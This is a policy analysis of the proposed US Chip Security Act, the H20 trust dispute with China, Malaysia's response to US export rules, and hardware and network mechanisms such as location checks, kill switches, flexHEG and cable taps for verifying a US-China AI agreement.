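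The Secretary could also meet the main requirement without adding any new function to a chip. Besides timed checks and on-site audits, the text allows periodic statements from a trusted company, such as an American cloud provider, that it still controls all its chips. The Secretary could choose different methods for different regions and companies, for example timed checks in Singapore and inspections in another country.

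Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the version the committee had passed in March because it listed "periodic" audits but did not require surprise ones. With enough warning, a company could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. Rehman wrote as a campaigner with no legal experience, but the Super Micro case shows why the timing of a visit matters. "Periodic" does not rule out unannounced visits, so the Commerce Department could require them without a change in the law.

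Rehman also objected to the deadlines. The assessment of further mechanisms could come up to two years after enactment, and the Secretary could then take another two years to require them, so improved mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. Rehman wanted the department to act well before these deadlines.

Huizenga's June amendment was in some ways weaker than the committee's March text. The March text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment required them only as far as they were consistent with the Commerce Department's recommendations. The March text also required the final rule to include a duty to report chips that failed verification, and the amendment made this optional.

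The amendment allowed the Secretary to waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, they were inconsistent with national-security interests, and existing export powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The waiver was partly a response to the worry that buyers might abandon American chips for products without such controls.

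The bill's requirement would apply to exports to any foreign country, so an H200 that Nvidia sold legally to a Chinese company could need a security mechanism, as could one sold to Malaysia. The bill covered products in the listed export categories and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". A future Secretary might use those words to include the H20, which the 2025 bill probably did not cover.

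### The route through the defence bill

Lawmakers attach other proposals to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senate leaders prepared to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would press American allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

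Passage was still uncertain under the plan. The day before the report appeared, Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defence bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war with Iran. The Trump administration had taken no public position on the three chip measures, and many technology companies opposed them.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on 17 July that Beijing also objected to the package. Its complaint about supply chains was broader than its accusation against the H20 a year before, as one would expect when two of the three measures restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment instead of checking where chips were.

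In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that reports about Huang had made Congress more likely to pass the measures (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first publicly supported the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico as calling this a significant endorsement. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

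The Chip Security Act was still not law on 4 December. Congress had yet to release the final defence bill, and the negotiators could have changed Huizenga's June wording. If the one-year deadline survived and the bill became law that month, the first mechanisms would have to be in place by December 2027.

### Foster's account and his plan for licences

On 12 November, Bill Foster, who had helped lead the House bill from the start, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately acknowledged that the company could implement the bill's measures. Newsroom America quotes him as saying that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

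Foster was promoting the bill, so his account of a private conversation is not decisive, but it is consistent with what Nvidia had said and done in public. The CAIS Action Fund quotes the company as saying that software for location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and Fleet Intelligence followed. Nvidia could have considered the technology feasible and still believed that a compulsory system would be too expensive, unreliable or unpopular with customers.

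It is also unclear which measures the representatives meant. The bill accepted timed signals from the chips. It also accepted inspections and company statements, which Nvidia's customers could arrange. Foster said he had not asked why Nvidia did not adopt such tools voluntarily.

The bill still lacked the rule on start-up licences that Foster had described to Reuters in May 2025. In November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and verification of that licence before the chip could connect.

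The issuer of such a licence would have the power over chips that Nvidia denied having over the H20. The Chip Security Act's kill-switch clause would not stop Congress from creating that power in a later law.

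## What the episode implies for controls built into chips

Opponents of controls inside AI chips cite the H20 dispute as a warning about how customers will react, though nobody has shown that the H20 contained such a control. Chinese officials were reacting to American proposals and to what they feared Nvidia had done. The dispute is good evidence that the mere prospect of a control can give a government grounds to discourage purchases, but much weaker evidence about how buyers would treat a control they could examine themselves.

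### Whether buyers will turn to other suppliers

CSIS calls the H20 dispute "an early example" of the backlash that built-in security features can cause. It argues that the more foreigners associate American chips with enforcement, the more easily other suppliers can present themselves as neutral. It expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to gain customers this way even if their products are no better. As a precedent, it cites the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have backed away from buying or reconsidered, partly because they worried about American control through its software.

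The F-35 case supports this argument better than the H20 case does, because the countries involved are friendly to the United States and have no general policy of replacing American technology. But they also had other reasons, including rising costs, and CSIS does not name a European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's for training large models.

China's response is weak evidence of how other buyers would react to controls built into chips. The Chinese government already wanted to depend less on American chips and could turn to Huawei. Chinese companies were much less reluctant. They were still asking about their H20 orders in September 2025, and a year later they faced triple the earlier price for servers with H200s. Because the refusal came mostly from Beijing, it shows little about what customers do when their government leaves the choice to them.

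Supporters of location checks reply that the checks target chips not licensed for China, so the consent that matters is from countries such as Malaysia, through which smugglers send them. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* adds that without such checks, US officials must either restrict exports broadly, which drives buyers towards Chinese chips, or approve more exports and accept more smuggling. On this view, location checks allow Malaysian companies to keep buying US chips.

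This is a good reply about smuggled chips, but the Chip Security Act could also apply to H200s sold legally to Chinese companies, and Beijing could refuse those chips.

### Malaysia's response to American chip rules

Malaysia has a lot to lose from American restrictions. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports nearly $100 billion of investment in the country's data centres since 2021. In June 2025, six weeks before the summons, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law. It still promised to assist any government that needed help monitoring trade in sensitive goods, Fortune (2025) reported. The ministry added that data centres were free to make their own commercial decisions.

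That October, Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to Lutnick proposing Malaysia as a test site for "novel anti-diversion strategies" in software and firmware. Shipments of chips with such features might clear customs faster in return. Cotton praised Malaysian officials for acting against smugglers but did not say in the letter whether they wanted to host the test.

Washington then chose the broad restrictions. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the US. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also covers data centres anywhere in the world that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is a total processing performance of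 12 million, which about 758 H100s would reach at 15,832 each.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues had already written in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that the US might extend its controls to third countries if it worried about smuggling through them, and that reliable location checks could instead let companies keep selling there.

The restrictions hurt Malaysia even before they took effect. Banking executives said on 13 November that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). The government still cooperated. It was investigating alleged re-exports and planned to tell 117 approved data-centre projects to comply once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions,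 probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the rules because they lacked proper records of who had the chips. He had asked the US for the names of companies importing them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). A location check could provide some of this information, but under the Chip Security Act it would go to the exporting companies and the Commerce Department, so Malaysia would still have to ask for it.

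The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips US companies produce in Malaysia go only to the US, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He said that Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

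Anwar's and Johari's comments suggest that Malaysia will help enforce American rules on American products but refuse to take sides against China. The evidence is indirect, since Anwar was talking about factories and Johari about import records rather than controls inside chips. Malaysia would probably accept a location check on Nvidia's chips. But it seems to consent because it lacks alternatives, and it could become less willing if Chinese companies began to export good AI chips in quantity.

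There is less evidence from other countries. CSIS expects some Middle Eastern governments to look for other suppliers but gives no example of one that has. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) favours attestation built into chips, and even limits on the computing power available to unverified work, on the condition that there is a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District but wrote as a researcher, not for Brazil. He objects more to control by one country than to the mechanism itself.

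### Proposals that make existing chips suspect

Public discussion of a mechanism can harm a product that lacks it. Yuyuan Tantian used the 2024 CNAS report as evidence against the H20, although the report described a system that chipmakers had yet to build. In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a commentary for CGTN, Durdu writes that American chips may already have licence locks and usage monitoring, and attributes this to "U.S. intelligence insights". Her list closely resembles the one that Yuyuan Tantian drew from CNAS. If it came from there, a think tank's recommendation was being presented as an intelligence finding within weeks.

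Keeping quiet about such mechanisms until they were ready would not have helped researchers much in 2025. The Ministry of State Security was already warning about backdoors in foreign chips without citing any American proposal, and Nvidia's control over firmware was publicly known. If researchers worked in private and their plans leaked, the plans would look more like a backdoor.

A better answer is to make the chip as open to inspection as the proposal. CNAS published its ideas, but that did not let a Chinese engineer check what was in an H20. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards body, independently review any mechanism before Congress makes it compulsory. It also wants to give buyers who volunteer for checks easier access to American chips. The review might satisfy an American company, but a Chinese or Malaysian buyer would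 want its own reviewers.

Openness is also not enough if the design can do too many things. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers should create a set of tools that governments "can choose to use (or not use) in the future", and that flexible mechanisms are therefore more valuable. This makes sense for officials who cannot predict which rules AI will need. For a buyer, flexibility means that inspecting the chip today does not reveal what it will do next year. A circuit that can only sign a challenge is less useful to Washington than a programmable one, but much easier for a foreign buyer to accept.

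Durdu's commentary suggests that some critics in China's state media would accept a narrower approach. She called the bill's purpose legitimate and asked for "transparent, and privacy-respecting solutions". She also pointed out that American agents had put trackers in shipments, which showed that officials could enforce location rules without building surveillance into the chip.

### From a location check to a kill switch

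In a location check, the chip only signs a challenge from a server, and the result doesn't affect how the chip runs. To turn this into a lock, engineers would need to add a server message indicating whether the chip passed, firmware that won't run without that message, and a clock or counter that makes old messages expire. The chip would then have an operating licence, and the issuer would check its location before each renewal.

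These additions are substantial, but Nvidia would not need a location check to make them. It could try to add a licence through firmware to a chip that had never reported its location, so the slope starts with control over firmware. A location check does make the later steps easier. It gets owners used to letting the chip answer an outside server, and it creates a register of which company has which chip, which an official would need to disable particular chips.

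Errors in a location check matter much more if the check can disable the chip. CSIS notes that large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been moved. A false alarm leads to a phone call or an inspection if the check only reports location, but an automatic lock could shut down an honest customer's business. Officials therefore have a practical reason not to add a lock, apart from any promise they make.

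People who want to know where chips are often want to be able to stop them too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which include a register of chip locations. Of those seven, four also include kill switches, another includes operating licences, and only two include neither. These proposals aim to restrain AI development worldwide and were designed with stronger controls in mind from the start, so the comparison probably overstates the risk that an export rule would go beyond location tracking.

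O'Gara and colleagues treat location checks and licences as separate mechanisms and say that a check could simply inform regulators. They also suggest combining the two, so that officials could deactivate smuggled chips in countries under export controls.

Legal barriers to a kill switch are weaker than technical ones. CSIS describes the 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process", but neither that draft nor the June 2026 version bans a kill switch. Requiring location checks would not by itself give the Commerce Department the power to switch chips off. Congress could grant that power later, however, and Foster already plans a bill on operating licences. An outright ban would be clearer, but Congress could repeal it. A foreign buyer gets more lasting protection from a chip designed so that the circuit that answers location checks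 cannot affect the rest of the chip.

There is also pressure to monitor who uses chips, which the debate about kill switches tends to miss. A chip in Malaysia can be at its licensed location while a Chinese company rents it over the internet. CSIS made this point about Singapore, and the November 2026 rule made it a legal problem, because officials now need to know who is using a data centre as well as where it is, and a location check can't identify the users. Officials may therefore next demand records of customers and their computing, which reveal far more about a business than a timed reply does.

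### What a Chinese-American agreement would need

One country imposes export controls on another, but researchers have also proposed agreements in which China and the US would each limit AI development and check that the other was complying. The two governments are a long way from such an agreement. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed a system in September 2026 for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, in talks that left out chip export controls. Within the week, they agreed to set up a channel for handling such incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Officials can use such a channel to warn each other, but not to check each other's compliance.

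In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), a professor at Western University in Canada, describes a possible agreement in which each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. This would give each country warning of the other's large training runs without requiring either to stop developing AI. Daley thinks both might want such an agreement if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, since a country that did expect this would have little reason to take part.

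The H20 dispute suggests four ways in which the hardware for such an agreement would have to differ from a control that Washington imposed.

Both countries would need to inspect the design, the firmware and samples of the finished product, and check what the mechanism collects while running. Daley calls for "filterability", meaning that the country under inspection can verify what the inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. Records of chip use might otherwise reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computers or which sites do military work.

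The US and Chinese governments could share control of firmware signing, so that every update needed a signature from each. Washington could not then add a licence check without Beijing's signature, but either government could delay an urgent security fix. Requiring both signatures for a licence that the chip needs to keep running would be dangerous, because both governments, instead of one, would be able to stop the chip by refusing to sign.

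For the same reason, the mechanism should report violations but be unable to disable anything. Penalties could instead be further inspections, the loss of trade benefits or the end of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten treat shutting down a whole site as a last resort and note that an operator can do it by cutting the power. That requires people at the site, so a foreign government could not do it secretly from a distance.

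Finally, the agreement would have to cover Chinese chips as well as American ones. Otherwise, China could train its largest models on Huawei's chips and declare nothing. With both included, Chinese officials might fear that an American chip was sending out secrets, while American officials might fear that a Chinese chip was underreporting its work.

Better technology would not settle all of this. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the US asked for seven. Neither figure came from a scientific calculation. The countries eventually agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. He expects a similar cycle with AI, in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about cheating, and those doubts lead the other side to demand more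 access.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The best-known design for checking chips from the inside is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, describes the engineering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives an overview.

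The design seals the AI chip, its memory and a second, smaller chip, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can read the data, the instructions and some of the chip's internal state. It can therefore count the chip's operations. It also encrypts and signs whatever leaves the enclosure, so another guarantee processor can confirm where a message came from and nobody in between can read or change it.

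An agreement like Daley's might work as follows. A company connects several thousand of these sealed units to train a model. The guarantee processors identify one another by their signatures, so the company can't secretly add an unmonitored chip. Each processor counts the work its own chip does. At the end of the month, the processors add up the counts and sign a statement that the total was below the agreed limit. A foreign inspector checks the signatures and learns only that fact, without seeing the model or its training data.

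In an optional last part of the design, the guarantee processor's firmware could enforce rules, for example by stopping work once the chip had reached the limit. This would make flexHEG an operating licence or something close to it. Whoever can change the firmware can change the rules, so the problem of who signs the updates, which made the H20 hard to trust, would also apply to flexHEG.

In other respects flexHEG would suit a suspicious buyer better than the H20 did. The guarantee processor would ideally be open source, and Ansari reports that flexHEG's designers recommend existing open designs for it. Because all traffic passes through this processor, it could also help a Chinese owner notice if the American chip behind it tried to send a message back to the United States, but it would not reveal a hidden timer in the chip's power supply. An owner could not open the sealed enclosure to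 look for a backdoor without setting off its tamper protection. Inspectors from both countries would instead have to choose units at random and take them apart before the rest went into service.

Ansari lists the design among mechanisms that still need research and development and have no working prototype. He repeats the CNAS estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the mechanisms. If work had begun in April 2026, when he wrote, that point would come between late 2031 and early 2034. Petrie and Aarne also describe a version that companies could retrofit to existing hardware, which might come sooner. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow a chip down by handling all its traffic, and a flaw in that one processor could defeat the whole system.

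### Checking the cables instead of the chip

Another approach is to leave the AI chips alone and monitor the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version in which neither country has to trust a processor made by the other.

A network tap on each cable receives a copy of everything that passes and computes a hash, a short string of digits that changes if the data changes even slightly. The hash doesn't reveal the data, but it prevents the operator from substituting different data later. An auditor can then pick a hash and demand the original data. The operator sends it to a separate facility, which confirms that it matches the hash and checks whether the work followed the rules, without passing on the operator's secrets. An operator who had sent out the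 results of a forbidden training run would have to hand over the evidence or fail the challenge.

The taps use passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre and contain no processor in which to hide a backdoor. When the system needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together. Each might pick a secret number and commit to it before either reveals its choice, so neither can control the combined result.

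Hashes cannot catch every message an operator might hide in the exact timing of packets, in unused parts of their headers, or in tiny variations in the signal itself. Cankaya and colleagues therefore add a gateway device that removes these variations before the data leaves. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, a small fraction of the cost of redesigning an AI chip.

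The method does not show everything that happens inside the building. A company could still run a forbidden job there, and the method aims to prevent the results from leaving secretly through the cables. Guards and cameras would have to stop someone from carrying the results out on a disk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers tapping the links between individual chips, which would reveal much more. These taps would be harder to build because the companies that make the links keep the technology secret and sometimes package it with the chip. The taps would also be useless if the chips encrypted their messages and nobody shared the key. FlexHEG relies on this kind of encryption, so engineers could not simply combine the two methods.

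Both countries must also trust the separate checking facility. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, proposes a data centre that both countries have verified, along with hardware that can do only one narrow job. A single building that both countries help construct and guard would give them much less to agree on than the insides of a million chips.

### Early tests and Chinese participation

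Some of this equipment is already being tested. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware company Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. In recomputation, a checker reruns a sample of the declared work and compares the results. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on H100 servers against a government-funded team of attackers, who decide how to test them and publish the failures too. This is the builders' own account. Both trials use Nvidia chips, so they don't show how the methods would work on Huawei's.

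In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveys tools for verifying AI workloads and concludes that they are not ready to use. He thinks a treaty pausing AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen.

Researchers from China have joined this work. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They call for research that both countries can trust and say that finding "mutually acceptable arrangements" will take more testing and contact with public authorities. Their paper is not Chinese government policy, but it shows that distrust of the H20 has not stopped Chinese specialists from considering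 verification that applies to both sides.

### Whose consent each mechanism needs

An American law can require a control without foreign agreement, but the control may not work unless the chip's owner cooperates, and the owner's government can forbid the purchase. The table covers consent in this practical sense.

| Mechanism | Who must consent | What the H20 case shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
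| Location check | The owner, who must let the chip answer, and the government of the country where it is; Beijing only for chips in China | A proposal can damage trust in a chip that it probably would not have covered | Whether buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf would refuse an open, documented check |
| Usage record | The owner and the customers whose work it records; both governments under a mutual agreement | Chinese officials disliked what buyers had to disclose to Washington | Whether Beijing would accept records that American data centres also had to keep |
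| Operating licence | Every owner, who would depend on the issuer for renewals, and the owner's government | Chinese state media treated a proposed licence as a function that chips might already have | Whether buyers would accept a licence if several countries controlled the key |
| Remote disablement | The owner and the owner's government, which would be giving a foreign power control over its computers | An unproven suspicion was enough for a public accusation | Whether anyone could disable an H20, or whether any country would knowingly buy a chip with such a switch |
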